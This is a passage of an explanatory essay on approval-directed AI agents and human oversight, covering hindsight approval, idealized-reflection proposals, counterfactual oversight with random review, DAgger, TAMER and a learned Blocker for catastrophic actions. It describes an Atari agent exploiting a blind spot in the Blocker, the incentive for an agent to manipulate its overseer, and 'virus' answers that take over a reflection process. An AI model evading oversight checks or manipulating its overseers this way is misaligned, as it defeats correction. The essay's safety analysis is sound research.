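Approval in advance is a rating based on what someone can know before the agent acts, while approval in hindsight is a rating they give after seeing the consequences. The telephone call and the few hours with the file both produce approval in advance, but with very different amounts of information. The evening rating falls in between, because the owner has seen the action but not yet its consequences.

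For an ideal judge, approval in advance and approval in hindsight can lead to the same choice. Let r(*o*) be how good the owner finds an outcome *o*. If she has information I before the action *a*, her perfectly calibrated advance rating is the expected value E[r(*o*) | *a*, I]. In hindsight, her rating is r(*o*). The agent doesn't yet know the outcome, so it predicts her hindsight rating as E[r(*o*) | *a*, J], where J is the agent's information. If I and J are the same, this prediction equals her advance rating.

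The ratings differ when the agent knows more than the owner would. Suppose the agent has found a faint pattern of fraud in thousands of old invoices. The owner might not see it after a few hours with the file, but in six months she would know that the money had gone to a thief. If she rates the action in hindsight, she can credit the agent for what it knew. Christiano lists hindsight among the resources a hypothetical overseer could use.

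Real people, though, often rate gambles that paid off too highly and precautions that proved unnecessary too harshly. The agent pays the invoice because the owner gives an unnecessary question only 0.5. If she rated asking 0.95 whatever the invoice turned out to be, asking would score 0.95 and paying 0.8, so the agent would ask.

The owner can also judge in hindsight only after the agent has acted, and only the action it took. For every other action, she still has to imagine what would have happened. Asking about her later judgment gives the agent a reason to manipulate her.

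The action can't affect the hypothetical owner, because she gives her rating in a situation where the agent hasn't acted. But she also never loses any money. The paid testers in Anthropic's coding study, who had nothing of their own at stake, approved most of the dangerous commands they saw. A question about a hypothetical owner should therefore specify that she takes the decision as seriously as if she could lose her own money.

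When the oracle learns from labelled examples, the timing of the labels matters more than the wording of the question. If the owner rates spring payments in autumn, after finding out which invoices were forged, the oracle learns to predict what she approves of in hindsight. Adding "before you know how it turns out" to the question won't change this, because the ratings still reflect what she found out later.

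### Replaced, divided and mistaken users

If the owner sells the firm, "the owner of the firm" then refers to the buyer, but a description that uses the seller's name still refers to the seller. An oracle trained on the seller's ratings will keep predicting her ratings. As it trains on the buyer's ratings, it may for a time predict a blend that matches neither person's opinions. A formal model of the seller doesn't change until somebody replaces the record that defines it.

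Under Christiano's proposal, an approval-directed agent can change its overseer if the current one would approve, so a seller who wants an orderly handover can get one. This depends on her recognizing a suitable successor, and it doesn't help if she dies without naming anyone or if she and the buyer dispute the sale. If the question identifies her by her email account, a thief who takes over the account becomes the user. For a firm, it is probably safest to describe the user as whoever has legal authority over its payments, and to have the agent stop when that authority is in doubt.

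When several people own the firm, the question has to specify how to combine their views. Suppose one of two partners rates paying the invoice 0.9 and holding it 0.4, while the other rates paying 0.4 and holding 0.7. The averages are 0.65 for paying and 0.55 for holding, so the agent pays. If the second partner had used the ends of the scale, rating paying 0 and holding 1, the averages would have been 0.45 and 0.7, and the agent would have held the invoice, although neither partner's order of preference had changed.

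Voting avoids the scale but may give no answer. Suppose three partners rank the actions as follows:

- pay, hold, ask
- hold, ask, pay
- ask, pay, hold

Two of the three prefer paying to holding, two prefer holding to asking, and two prefer asking to paying. Whichever action the agent takes, a majority would have preferred another.

Eckersley's *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* discusses a related difficulty that arises when a system must pursue several objectives that nobody can reduce to one another. Ethicists have proved impossibility theorems about such cases, and Eckersley concludes in the subtitle that an advanced AI should not have a utility function. Asking about single actions makes agreement more likely, but it doesn't remove the problem, since the three partners still disagree about some of them. Partners who want quite different futures for the firm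 may, for example, all approve of ringing a supplier about a changed bank account. The designer can also have the agent use the lowest of the partners' ratings instead of the average, which favours actions that none of them strongly objects to.

A single user may also be wrong about her own interests. Suppose the owner likes to pay a £10,000 invoice 30 days early to get a 0.5% discount. This saves her £50, but the firm has to borrow the money at 12% a year, which costs about £99 in interest. An imitation learner would pay early because she always tells it to. An oracle that predicts how she would rate the payment once she understood the situation would probably predict a low rating, because a few hours are enough to do this sum.

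The designer can't identify her mistake from her payment records alone, because they fit an owner who wants to save money and has got the sum wrong just as well as one who enjoys discounts and doesn't mind what they cost. A preference for simple explanations doesn't help either, since "she likes paying early" is simpler than a wish to save money combined with an error about interest. The designer has to add an assumption about which of her habits are mistakes, or find a way to ask her.

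Other mistakes are about motives. *Normative extrapolated volition* describes someone who wants revenge on a rival family but would give it up after a long talk about what revenge does to civilizations over time. It also describes someone who wants to ban green shoes and believes he means well, but would change his mind if he saw a printout of his emotions and found a lot of bitterness towards people who wear them. The owner might likewise pay a supplier late because he was once rude to her, and tell herself she is being careful with cash.

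Correcting the owner about interest rates keeps the question about someone close to who she is now. Correcting her about her grudge moves it further from her, and she might reasonably object if the agent promptly paid the man because of a conversation she never had. The agent could instead tell her what it thinks she is overlooking and let her decide. If she rates that approach highly, the agent will take it.

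### Judging an action or a whole future

The question could instead ask the user to judge the entire future that would follow from each action. In *Abstract approval-direction*, Christiano argues that people could probably do this well only after learning more than humanity yet knows, becoming much wiser and very different, and settling every open question about what kind of society they want. Rating an action, as in his example of choosing between two boxes, requires the judge to know only what the system knows. If she also thinks for at least as long as the system does, it can choose as well by predicting her opinion as by predicting the facts itself.

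As a result, a person can actually make the judgment, by spending a week considering a proposed action with the help of AI assistants and then rating it. Developers can train an oracle on such ratings. Nobody can do the reflection that judging a whole future would require.

Someone who assigns a value to every possible future also has to decide how to treat infinite values and tiny chances of enormous gains. A mistake there could commit the agent to something monstrous. An overseer who rates actions doesn't need a general theory of such cases, as long as she recognizes a monstrous proposal and rates it low.

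A search through whole futures also gives the judge more chances to be fooled. *Siren worlds and the perils of over-optimised search* describes futures that are terrible but look irresistible on inspection, and argues that an unrestricted search would find some. Christiano's early proposal, in which a person judges after very long reflection, inspired the idea. A future arranged entirely for show may look better than one that also has to be good to live in, so an agent that picks the best-looking future may choose a siren world even if truly good futures are more common. The post considers the argument that they should be more common, because a siren world needs both the misery and a vast apparatus to hide it. A choice between paying, holding and asking leaves much less room for misleading options, though an agent that can write any email has more.

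The most demanding requirement in Christiano's argument is that the judge know everything the system knows. A future assistant that has studied every invoice in the country may have reasons that the owner would need more than a week to understand. Christiano considers it an open question whether AI assistants could explain enough to her. If they can't, her judgment of a single action may be uninformed too, although she still has far less to learn than someone judging whole futures.

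Judging actions one at a time also makes it harder to keep an agent's behaviour consistent. Christiano grants in *Indirect decision theory* that maximizing the expected value of the future might be a very useful principle for organizing a system, and he is unsure whether maximizing the value of actions could replace it. With a single measure of how the future should go, every part of the system can work towards the same end. Actions that are rated separately may not form a sensible plan. The owner might approve each of ten supplier payments and then have no money left for wages on Friday. To prevent this, the agent has to include the bank balance and the coming wage bill in its question about every payment.

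## Asking what the user would conclude after long reflection

The owner can notice a changed bank account after a few hours with the file, but she may need longer to decide whether to leave the firm to her daughter or to its staff, which depends on what she owes each of them and how the firm would fare over decades. On that question, an oracle that predicts her opinion after one afternoon will predict a half-formed one. Christiano has worked on several definitions of the opinion she would reach with far more time and help. These are examples of what Bostrom calls indirect normativity, in which a designer specifies an AI's values as what somebody would conclude under ideal conditions, instead of writing the values down.

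### A person with an unlimited computer

Christiano's 2012 formalization is a mathematical description of a person working at a computer. The person, H, is a model of a particular human brain. The designer records the brain's activity and defines H as the model that a brute-force search would find to explain the recordings. The computer, T, runs ordinary programs but has unlimited memory and speed. H works at T for as long as she likes, then outputs a number, U, which the AI tries to maximize.

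This process defines U without ever being run, just as a formula can define a number too large to write out. The AI only has to form beliefs about U. U depends on what the AI does because H can use T to simulate the Earth, including the AI, and set U based on what happens in the simulation. When Christiano announced the idea on LessWrong, in *formalizing value extrapolation*, he warned that nobody would want to run an AI with these values. He thought a precise definition would at least allow precise objections.

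*Safe AI from question-answering* uses the same kind of deliberation to choose individual actions. The modelled user deliberates in a simple environment defined by the designer, where she might grow smarter, found new branches of science, simulate a civilization or study what the AI is thinking and why. She then outputs 0 or 1 to choose between two actions. For instance, 0 could mean drafting a will that favours the daughter, and 1 drafting one that favours the staff.

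To predict her output, the oracle has to reason about a deliberation that it cannot carry out. Christiano argues that people can already do this. We are confident that H would not conclude in favour of torturing people, so an AI that reasons as well as we do should be confident of it too. One commenter on LessWrong replied with a variation in which the designer replaces the brain recordings with a cryptographic hash of them, a short code that nobody can reverse in practice. The definition still picks out the same person, because an unlimited search could recover the recordings, and we still know what she thinks of torture. But the AI cannot learn this from the definition. Christiano had suggested that the AI could borrow people's understanding of one another, or just ask them. The commenter doubted that an early AI could understand people well enough to do either. Language models have learned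 a lot about people from text, which makes this less of a problem.

Nobody can run the deliberation to see how it comes out, and better models do not change this. The designer therefore cannot test whether the definition is sensible or give the oracle even one example of a correct answer. The oracle has to extrapolate from judgments that people made in an afternoon to judgments that would take them centuries, and it may not do this well.

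H, the person in the definition, also lives under very strange conditions. In the 2012 discussion, Christiano expected her to begin by creating a pleasant place to work and some company, perhaps copies of herself. Commenters worried that she would drift from her original values, or put off the question forever to enjoy artificial pleasures. She could also hang the computer by starting a program that never ends, with catastrophic results. A time limit of, say, a million years would prevent most such accidents, but not all, because H must eventually be able to run programs of any length.

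Christiano himself pointed out that anyone who found an infinitely powerful computer on her desk would realize she was in a hypothetical situation. He thought this discovery would change his own views about how much people in hypothetical situations matter. Another commenter added that if H is at all selfish, she may want the AI to serve her rather than the living person whose brain she models. *Safe AI from question-answering* raises the concern that the user will decide she is in a simulation and start behaving erratically.

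Christiano replies that none of these problems is fatal, and that a failed system would probably just not work. This is plausible if the user becomes erratic, because her outputs would then have little to do with the decision. The oracle would assign each option a probability near 50%, and a long series of arbitrary yes-or-no choices would mostly produce gibberish. His reply is less plausible if she changes her mind in a consistent direction, for example by coming to care mainly about simulated people. The oracle would predict that change, and the agent would act on it competently.

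Even a sane and well-meaning H might change so much that her original self would not recognize her. In *On the limits of idealized values*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with full information and a brain the size of a galaxy. It shows him its ideal world, in which patterns of light bounce between tiny mirrored machines. It admits that the patterns are probably not conscious, and can explain their appeal only by saying that they are a bit like happiness. Carlsmith would rather have a field of happy puppies. The larger self tells him gravely that this would be a terrible mistake, and he cannot tell whether it has discovered something precious or gone wrong.

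### Judgments that agree with themselves

Christiano's *Implementing our considered judgment* replaces the endless deliberation with a great many short ones. A person receives a question Q and has a few days to answer it. She can read, program, run experiments and talk to friends. She can also put any other question to a function J, which answers at once. Christiano writes R^J(Q) for the answer she gives when she has J to consult. He says that J reflects her considered judgment if

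J(Q) = R^J(Q) for every question Q.

J already gives the answers that she would give after a few days with J's help, so more reflection of this kind doesn't change them. This makes J a fixed point of the operation that turns J into R^J. The agent then only has to compute J("What should the machine do?") and carry out the answer.

At least one J like this always exists if J can answer at random. Christiano limits questions and answers to computer files of at most a gigabyte, so there are finitely many of each. A randomized J is therefore a finite but enormous table that gives the probability of every answer to every question. The set of all such tables is closed and bounded, and any weighted average of two tables is another table. A small change in the table's probabilities causes only a small change in the probabilities of the person's own answers, because she can consult J only so many times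 in a few days. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem states that a continuous operation on such a set leaves at least one point unchanged.

Some questions have a fixed point only if J can answer randomly. Suppose the person asks J the same question she has been given, then answers the opposite. If J always says "yes", she says "no", and if J always says "no", she says "yes", so no definite answer is a fixed point. But if J says "yes" with probability *p*, she says "yes" with probability 1 − *p*, and the two are equal when *p* is one half.

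Chess shows how much J can add to an ordinary person's ability. If it is White's turn and she is asked whether White can force a win, she lists White's legal moves, asks J about the position after each one, and answers yes if White can force a win after at least one of them. If it is Black's turn, she answers yes only if White can force a win after every Black move. She recognizes checkmates herself. Her answers are therefore right for finished games, then for positions one move from the end, then two, and so on back to the opening. She never thinks more than one move ahead, yet J plays perfectly. The same method works for a long computation, where she does one step and asks J for the result of the rest, and for a search through many proposals, which she can keep dividing in half.

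J can't provide facts that the person couldn't find out in the time available, such as the exact mass of Mars. Christiano doesn't think this matters much when the question is what to do, because the right answer may be to run an experiment. For the odd invoice, the right answer would be to ring the supplier.

A fixed point can still give wrong answers. Chess games can loop, and if two positions lead only to each other, J is consistent whether it labels both as wins for White or neither. Only the second labeling is right, so the person has to design questions that can't lead back to each other, for example by counting the moves.

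Circular questions can also give a rare answer enormous influence. Suppose the person is looking for the best plan for the firm and has a 1% chance of finding it unaided. She then asks J the same question and keeps J's plan if it is better than hers. If J gives the best plan with probability *p*, she ends up with it with probability 0.01 + 0.99*p*. At a fixed point this equals *p*, which is possible only if *p* = 1, so she is certain to end up with the best plan. The same calculation applies to a plan that merely looks best to her. If she had a one-in-a-million chance of coming up with a worthless but irresistible plan unaided, she would be just as certain to end up with that plan. Christiano calls this way of searching dangerous.

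Christiano's extreme case is a "virus", an answer V that leads anyone who reads it to answer V to whatever question they are working on. If J answers V to everything, a person who consults J reads V and answers V, so J is a fixed point. Christiano thinks a complete takeover is unlikely, because the person can answer some questions without consulting J, and perhaps no answer could influence a reader that strongly. He is more concerned about milder cases, in which a misleading answer to one question spoils the answers to many related ones.

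Christiano's main remedy is for the person to check the process as she goes. Before each step, she can ask J whether the step might introduce an error, and before reading an answer, whether reading it would lead her into a mistake. She can also split the work into smaller questions and check results in several ways. He compares this to computing with unreliable parts, which works only if the corrections remove more errors than they add.

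Suppose each answer relies on ten others and is wrong if any of them is. If the simplest answers are wrong 1% of the time, the next layer is wrong about 10% of the time and the layer above it about 63%. If the person instead gets every sub-answer in three independent ways and takes the majority, the 1% falls to 0.03%, and an answer built from ten of these is wrong only 0.3% of the time. This requires the checks to be independent, but an argument that fools her once will probably fool her again, so repetition helps far more with slips than with persuasive nonsense. If scrutiny were not enough, Christiano would restrict her to questions that never lead back to themselves.

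Whether reflection produces wisdom depends on who is reflecting. A four-year-old with access to her own considered judgment would still play terrible chess and have silly opinions about political economy, and a much wiser being might think the same of us. Christiano hopes that adults have crossed a threshold, because they know to ask questions like, "How should I approach this?" and can use the answer within a few days. He thinks this is fairly clear for chess and mathematics but only likely elsewhere. Even without such a threshold, he thinks our considered judgment would probably be much wiser than our current judgment.

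This person spends a few days on a question in familiar surroundings, so she has less reason than the person at the unlimited computer to think she is in a simulation. Developers can also test a candidate for J by picking a question, letting a real person work on it with J's help, and comparing her answer with J's. Christiano's method for training a predictor to approximate J uses such comparisons. However, they only test whether the answers agree, and V would pass every one of them.

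Carlsmith makes a general version of this complaint. He argues that if a procedure for improving someone's values is supposed to be right because she would endorse it after going through it, then almost any procedure qualifies. Someone brainwashed into wanting nothing but paperclips may well say that the brainwashing helped her see the truth. Christiano does not rely on agreement alone, since he grants that the quality of the answers depends on how the person produces them. But then the fixed point itself adds no assurance, and all of the assurance has to come from the person's methods and care.

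### Handing the decision to tomorrow's self

A later construction starts from the living user and moves away from her one short step at a time. It appears in an appendix to *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center. The main report is about getting an AI to answer plain factual questions honestly, such as whether a diamond is still in its vault or a thief has tampered with the camera. The appendix discusses how, if this problem were solved, the answers could guide an AI whose actions have distant consequences. The AI can't simply answer "How good are the consequences?", because the answer may depend on ideas nobody has had yet.

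The AI knows what would happen to its user over the next day under various plans. Suppose in one possible future the AI locks the door and the user has dinner and a good night's sleep. In another, the door stays open and she misses a meal. Today's user asks factual questions about both futures and picks the version of herself she would rather trust with her decisions, presumably the one who ate and slept well. Call this version H₁. The AI then predicts which version H₁ would choose from the same range of possible futures, and calls that one H₂. It repeats this step for a long time, then chooses an action by predicting how much the last person in the chain would like it.

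Nobody in the chain has to judge anything far away. Today's owner has no idea who should get the firm, but she can recognize the conditions under which she would think about it sensibly tomorrow. She chooses the first delegate, and each delegate chooses the next until one has an opinion on the matter. This gives her some protection against a vastly expanded future self whose tastes she finds baffling, because she never has to approve the whole change at once. She can also choose somebody else to succeed her, for example if she is about to die. Since the AI is uncertain about the future, each delegate chooses a set of possible successors with probabilities attached. Christiano and colleagues expect the resulting problem of combining many people's views to have a solution, but do not give one.

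They make four further assumptions:

- Keeping people safe and fairly happy is relatively easy, even while the AI carries out complex plans to gain influence and keep options open.
- People accept a future in which AI systems do the basics, by today's moral standards, and mostly wait for later generations to work out what is good.
- The AI can reason about what people want and what future people will say at least as well as the appendix does.
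- The people in the chain are basically reasonable and can follow reasoning of the same difficulty.

The assumption about waiting makes the AI's job much easier than it sounds. According to Christiano and colleagues, an AI can serve distant people by keeping them safe, gathering resources useful for many purposes, and handing over control once they know what they want. It doesn't have to predict their opinions in any detail. The owner's assistant could keep the firm solvent and put off any irreversible transfer without knowing whether the last delegate favours the daughter or the staff. A rival AI that seeks power for itself would also have to think about passing resources to its future copies, which would pass them to later ones. An equally capable AI should therefore be able to reason about the long chain, as long as it understands what its user means by being safe and well.

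Small errors can build up along such a chain. With daily steps, twenty years takes about 7,300 choices. If each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a lasting mistake that no later delegate corrects, the chance of at least one such mistake is about 52%. Christiano and colleagues reply that people already live this way. They make daily choices that affect who they will be tomorrow, and they rely on each day's self to keep working toward good conclusions. Someone who wants to change slowly and carefully can also do so within the chain.

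This is a fair answer to people who think ordinary life is a safer route to wisdom. But searching thousands of possible futures for the most appealing one favours successors who look more trustworthy than they are, and ordinary life involves no such search. Christiano and colleagues note this risk and suggest that the user could trust a range of possible successors instead of a single favourite.

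The local checks also miss some changes. Suppose a brilliant marketer shows the owner a ten-second advertisement that will, five years later, make her want to devote her life to paperclips. The next day she is fed, rested and apparently unchanged. Christiano and colleagues propose comparing her with versions of herself who saw other advertisements. She has no preference today about which one she sees, and nearly all the other versions will think devoting her life to paperclips is a bad idea, so the average judgment will reject it without the AI having to detect the manipulation.

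An unusual version of the user isn't always the mistaken one, though. If breathing most gas mixtures other than ordinary air slowly drove people insane, the sane version would be the unusual one. Christiano and colleagues would go with the average unless there is a good argument against it, such as that one version lives in the conditions closest to those people are adapted to. They regard this remedy as a first guess that needs much more work.

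### When the reflective selves disagree

Averaging is harder to justify when the versions differ for respectable reasons. Carlsmith's example is a novel that turns its readers into egoists without stating anything false. An altruist who read it would call the change a revelation, while one who didn't would call it brainwashing. Similarly, the owner may conclude that the firm belongs in the family if she spends the coming year with her grandchildren, or that the staff have earned it if she spends the year on the shop floor. Both versions of her could know the same facts and approve of how they reached their conclusions.

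More deliberation may not settle the matter, and Carlsmith finds no natural place to stop. If ten copies of him thinking for a thousand years would define what he should value, he asks, why not a hundred copies, or a billion years, or another committee to check the first? In Christiano's constructions, the designer picks the length, either a few days per question or a day per link. This makes the answer definite, but someone who prefers a different length can ask why the designer's choice should count for more than theirs.

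Carlsmith considers the reply that reflection converges, so that the order of the books and the number of copies make no difference, but he treats this as a hope. He is more confident that his possible selves would partly agree. Hardly any of them would want to fill the universe with helium or eat as many bricks as possible, and he might reasonably prefer what any of the others would choose to what he would do without further thought. In his view, no idealized self has authority over a person unless she decides to give it some.

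An agent can act on what most versions of the user agree on without knowing which version is right. Nearly every version of the firm's owner would want the assistant to keep the accounts honest, pay the wages and not sell the firm behind her back, so it can act on all of this. The versions disagree about the succession, so the assistant can draft both wills, explain what each version of her would say, and leave the signing to her.

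## Training the oracle on an overseer's answers

Whatever question the designer chooses, the oracle has to learn from a real overseer's answers, and she has time to answer only a few of the agent's questions. If she answers only easy questions, or questions that never come up in the agent's work, the oracle can match all of her answers and still make bad decisions.

### A coin toss before each decision

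Christiano's way of choosing the questions is counterfactual oversight, the rare consultations proposed in *Human in counterfactual loop*. Whenever the agent needs the overseer's opinion, the procedure is as follows:

1. The agent tosses a biased coin that comes up heads with a small probability, such as 0.001%.
2. On heads, it sends the decision and its context to the overseer, who can reply long after the agent has acted.
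3. On heads or tails, the oracle predicts what she would say if the coin had come up heads, and the agent acts on the prediction.

Her real answers then become training examples. Because the agent always acts on the prediction, it behaves the same way whether or not she reviews the decision.

*Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*, Christiano's essay on the website Arbital, compares this with the usual practice of collecting labelled examples, training a system on them and then deploying it. The usual practice goes wrong if the world changes, or if the examples contain a coincidence. For example, if every forged invoice in the examples came from abroad, the oracle might learn to trust any domestic invoice. Under counterfactual oversight, any live decision may become a training example. As long as the oracle can't predict the coin, the reviewed decisions can't differ noticeably from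 the others. Christiano thinks this is more than most systems need, but values it as a solution that takes fairly few resources and should still work for very powerful systems. *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* (Dai, 2019) equates a related design with the same kind of training.

The procedure saves a lot of labour. Suppose a company runs the office assistant for thousands of firms, and the assistants make a million decisions a day. The company's reviewers examine 0.001% of these, or ten a day. At three hours each, that takes 30 hours a day, or about four full-time jobs. Looking at all million decisions for one second each would take about 278 hours and produce only snap judgments.

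The drawback is that reviewers almost never see rare situations. A situation that arises once in 100,000 decisions comes up ten times a day, but reviewers see it only about once in 27 years. A clean record is therefore weak evidence about such cases. If the reviewers agreed with all 3,650 decisions they saw in a year, they could be 95% confident that the error rate was below about 0.08%. At that rate, the system could still make about 800 bad decisions a day, all of the same dangerous kind.

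Christiano expects a sophisticated oracle to fill many of these gaps from other information. Someone who hears "Please be careful with those boxes" can guess that the speaker would object to dropping them, without having seen any boxes dropped. A weaker oracle needs more real answers, although many similar agents can share them. Even with a sophisticated oracle, the overseer can't stop answering entirely, because she would forget how to do the job. But she could stay in practice by reviewing a few decisions a day across a whole warehouse of machines, rather than a few from each.

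Sharing answers works less well when users want different things. At Christiano's rate, an assistant that makes 200 decisions a day for one firm would consult its owner once in 500 days. Other owners' answers would teach the oracle about invoices but not about her preferences. A more sensible starting rate is 1%, or twice a day.

Christiano also suggests a test of whether to trust the predictions. Developers record the context of some decisions, have people deliberate about them at length, and check whether the oracle's prediction or a person's decision in the moment was closer to the conclusion they reach. If the oracle's predictions are closer, the case for having a person make the decision in real time is much weaker.

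### A log of questions and answers

*Implementing our considered judgment* uses a similar procedure to approximate J, the function that gives the answer a person would reach after a few days with J's help. A program keeps a log L of past questions, each followed by the person's answer. A general-purpose predictor, called Predict, guesses the next entry in the log. To answer a new question Q, the program imagines adding Q to the log and takes the predicted next entry:

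J(Q) = Predict(L + Q)

One percent of the time, the program also generates a random training question, has the person work on it with J's help, and adds the question and her answer to the log. If Predict were perfect, J would reflect her considered judgment exactly.

Real predictors make mistakes, and training on random questions doesn't prevent the ones that matter. Each question is a computer file, and nearly all random files are gibberish. Christiano puts the share at 99.999%. If the person answers every meaningless file with "this is not a question", a predictor that always gives this answer will be wrong on only about one in 100,000 training questions, but it will be wrong on every question that makes sense.

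The person would have trouble too. If 100,000 coin tosses happened to spell out a sensible question about scientific method, she should suspect that something strange was going on. The log would then record her answers when suspicious, and developers could hardly test whether she was answering normally.

Christiano fixes this by training on the kinds of questions that J actually receives. The program marks each log entry with a 0 if it contains a question and the person's answer, or a 1 if it contains only a question that J was actually asked. When the program needs a training question, it writes a 1 and lets Predict produce what comes next, which should be a typical question for J. The person answers it with J's help. The program then tosses a fair coin to decide whether to log a 0 followed by this question and her answer, or a 1 followed by a random question from those J has just handled,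 including any she asked while answering.

The entries marked 1 keep the training questions up to date. If the firm's staff begin asking about pensions, pension questions appear in the log, Predict learns to assign them a higher probability, and the person soon gets some to answer. The questions also make sense, so she has no reason to be suspicious. Rare questions remain a problem, because they are as rare in training as they are in use.

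In a later essay, *Steps towards safe AI from online learning*, Christiano does not use invented questions. The overseer scores the oracle's answer to a real question from −1 to 1, and may ask the oracle further questions while she decides. She then scores its answer to one of these further questions, chosen at random, in the same way, and so on down to a fixed depth. Each question has a level, and she can check the oracle's answers at one level only with its answers from the level below, so no question can lead back to itself. She can also wait before scoring, for example to see whether a building the oracle designed stands up. Other AI systems also help her check the answers.

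### When the agent's mistakes change what it sees

A similar mismatch between training and use arises when an agent takes many actions in a row, because each action affects the situations that come next. Suppose developers train the assistant on records of how the owner handled her post. She always answered suppliers within a day, so the records contain no angry reminders. If the assistant overlooks a letter, it will eventually get such a reminder and have no example of how to reply.

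Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, state how bad this can get. A learner imitates an expert for T steps, each of which costs between 0 and 1. Let ε be the probability that the learner chooses a different action from the expert. There are two bounds on how much more the learner's run costs, depending on where ε is measured:

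- in situations that the expert reaches: extra cost ≤ T²ε
- in situations that the learner itself reaches: extra cost ≤ uTε

Here u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over right after it. The first bound contains T² because the learner makes about Tε first mistakes, and each can spoil up to T steps.

With 100 steps and a 1% error rate, the first bound is 100, which is the maximum possible, so it guarantees nothing. The second bound is 1 if u is 1, and 5 if u is 5. For a run of 10 steps, the first bound is also 1, so the danger comes mainly from the length of the run. The bounds are worst cases, but if the first mistake makes every later step wrong, a learner with a 1% error rate still gets about 37 of its 100 steps wrong on average.

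The second bound is better only if the expert can recover from the learner's mistakes. If the assistant sends the firm's money to a thief, for example, the owner may not be able to get it back. In that case u can be as large as T, which makes the two bounds the same.

Measuring ε in the learner's own situations requires training it there. Ross and colleagues do this with an algorithm called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation:

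1. The expert performs the task, and a learner trains on the expert's actions.
2. The learner performs the task, possibly with the expert choosing some of the actions.
3. The expert labels every situation that came up with the action it would have taken.
4. The learner retrains on all the labels so far, and the process returns to step 2.

After enough rounds, at least one of the learners has an extra cost of no more than uTε plus a constant. Here ε is the error rate of the best single policy on all the situations gathered, so DAgger can't help if no available policy imitates the expert well. The number of rounds needed grows roughly in proportion to uT. The proof, which bounds the learner's regret, also assumes unlimited practice runs in each round, an expert whose share of the actions shrinks quickly, and a bowl-shaped measure of error that is never lower than the rate of disagreement. With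 only a few runs per round, the number of rounds needed grows with the square of uT, and the guarantee holds only with high probability. Large neural networks generally don't meet the assumption about the measure of error, so the proof doesn't cover them, though DAgger is still a sensible method for training them.

DAgger worked well in the racing game Super Tux Kart, where a human expert steered a kart around a track floating in space. A learner trained only on the expert's laps did not improve with more data, because the laps were all alike and never showed how to recover from a mistake. With DAgger, the kart stopped falling off the track after 15 rounds of one lap each. In Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program that always jumped well before an obstacle, so a learner trained only on its play often got stuck against one. A learner trained with DAgger also got into that situation,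 but it received the expert's labels for it and learned to escape.

The gain was smaller in reading handwritten words, where earlier decisions mattered only because the program used its guess at one letter to help guess the next. The program read 85.5% of letters correctly when trained with DAgger, compared with 83.6% with ordinary training.

Counterfactual oversight shares DAgger's main advantage, because the overseer reviews situations that the agent itself has reached. However, both methods let a learner act before it is competent. Early mistakes are harmless in the racing game, which puts a fallen kart back on the track, but an office assistant learning this way would make mistakes with real money.

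### Keys for praise and a hand on the brake

Knox and Stone's TAMER system chose actions by predicted human ratings five years before Christiano's essay on approval-directed agents. In *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (2009), people trained game-playing agents by pressing one key for good behaviour and another for bad. TAMER learns a model of the trainer's ratings and takes the action with the highest predicted rating in the current situation. It doesn't add up predicted later ratings, because the trainer has already considered an action's long-term effects when rating it. MONA, a more recent training method, relies on a similar restriction.

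TAMER doesn't treat a missing rating as feedback, since the trainer may have stopped paying attention. In fast games, the agent acts again before the trainer can rate its last action. In Mountain Car, where a car has to rock back and forth to get up a hill, the agent acted about every 0.15 seconds, so TAMER spread each rating over the actions taken between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds earlier.

Nine people trained agents to play Tetris and nineteen trained agents for Mountain Car. At least a quarter of each group couldn't program. After two practice runs, the Tetris trainers' agents cleared an average of 65.89 lines per game by the third game. Methods that learned from the game's score alone had cleared five lines or fewer by then, but the best of them cleared more than 586,000 lines per game after 3,000 games. Most of TAMER's trainers stopped giving ratings by the end of the fifth game because they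 didn't think the agent could get any better. This fits the worry that approval limits an agent's ability, although TAMER's simple model of the ratings may also have limited the agent.

TAMER's agents got bad ratings after they made mistakes. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) tried to prevent certain mistakes altogether. A person watches a learning agent play and blocks any action she considers catastrophic. The system substitutes a safe action and penalizes the agent. It also records every action and whether she blocked it, and a classifier called the Blocker learns from these records to imitate her. Once the Blocker does well on records it hasn't seen, it takes over from her.

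Two of the researchers watched the agents play for about 4.5 hours. In Pong, they counted it as a catastrophe when the agent's paddle came near the bottom of the screen, and in Space Invaders when the agent shot its own barriers. The Blocker prevented every catastrophe in both games, and the agents still learned to play well. The Pong Blocker even stopped an agent that the researchers had trained to seek catastrophes.

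Penalizing catastrophic actions without blocking them worked much worse. Once an agent in Pong had learned to avoid the forbidden zone, it got no more penalties and began to forget what it had learned. Its probability of taking a catastrophic action kept varying between one in a billion and three in ten. The Blocker had stopped learning by then, so it could not forget in this way.

Road Runner was harder. The researchers wanted the agent never to die on the first level, but an agent can earn more points by dying at the right moment and repeating the level. The first Blocker worked until the agent had played about 16 million frames. The agent then learned to wait for the Coyote to kill it in the top right corner of the screen, a position that the Blocker apparently didn't classify as dangerous. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in 20,000 labels and retrained the Blocker,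 which cut the death rate by a factor of 20. The agent still died at a rate of 0.0001 deaths per frame, compared with 0.005 without oversight.

### The price of rare examples

Saunders and colleagues give a formula for the time that a person has to spend watching:

time = (time per label) × (observations per catastrophe) × (catastrophes needed)

In Pong, this was 0.8 seconds per observation × 166 observations per catastrophe × 120 catastrophes, or about four and a half hours. It was that short only because a new agent attempts catastrophes often. Once the agent had learned to avoid the forbidden zone, it attempted one about every 100,000 observations. At that rate from the start, collecting the same 120 examples would have taken 110 days. For Montezuma's Revenge, a game with many rooms to explore, the researchers estimate at least a year.

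Rare situations are a problem here too. A better agent makes fewer dangerous mistakes, so the overseer must review more randomly sampled decisions to find each one. Saunders and colleagues suggest using agents that look for catastrophes, or calling the overseer only when the agent approaches unfamiliar territory. They add that whatever decides when to call the overseer must never miss a new kind of catastrophe, which is nearly as hard as recognizing catastrophes.

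Counterfactual oversight can use a milder version of this. For example, the assistant could consult the owner on one in 100 payments to new accounts and one in 100,000 of its other decisions. The oracle would then train on a thousand times as many examples of these risky payments. The estimate of the overall error rate stays accurate if developers give each answer about a new account a thousandth of the usual weight. However, someone has to know in advance which kinds of decisions are risky.

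### Labels from other models

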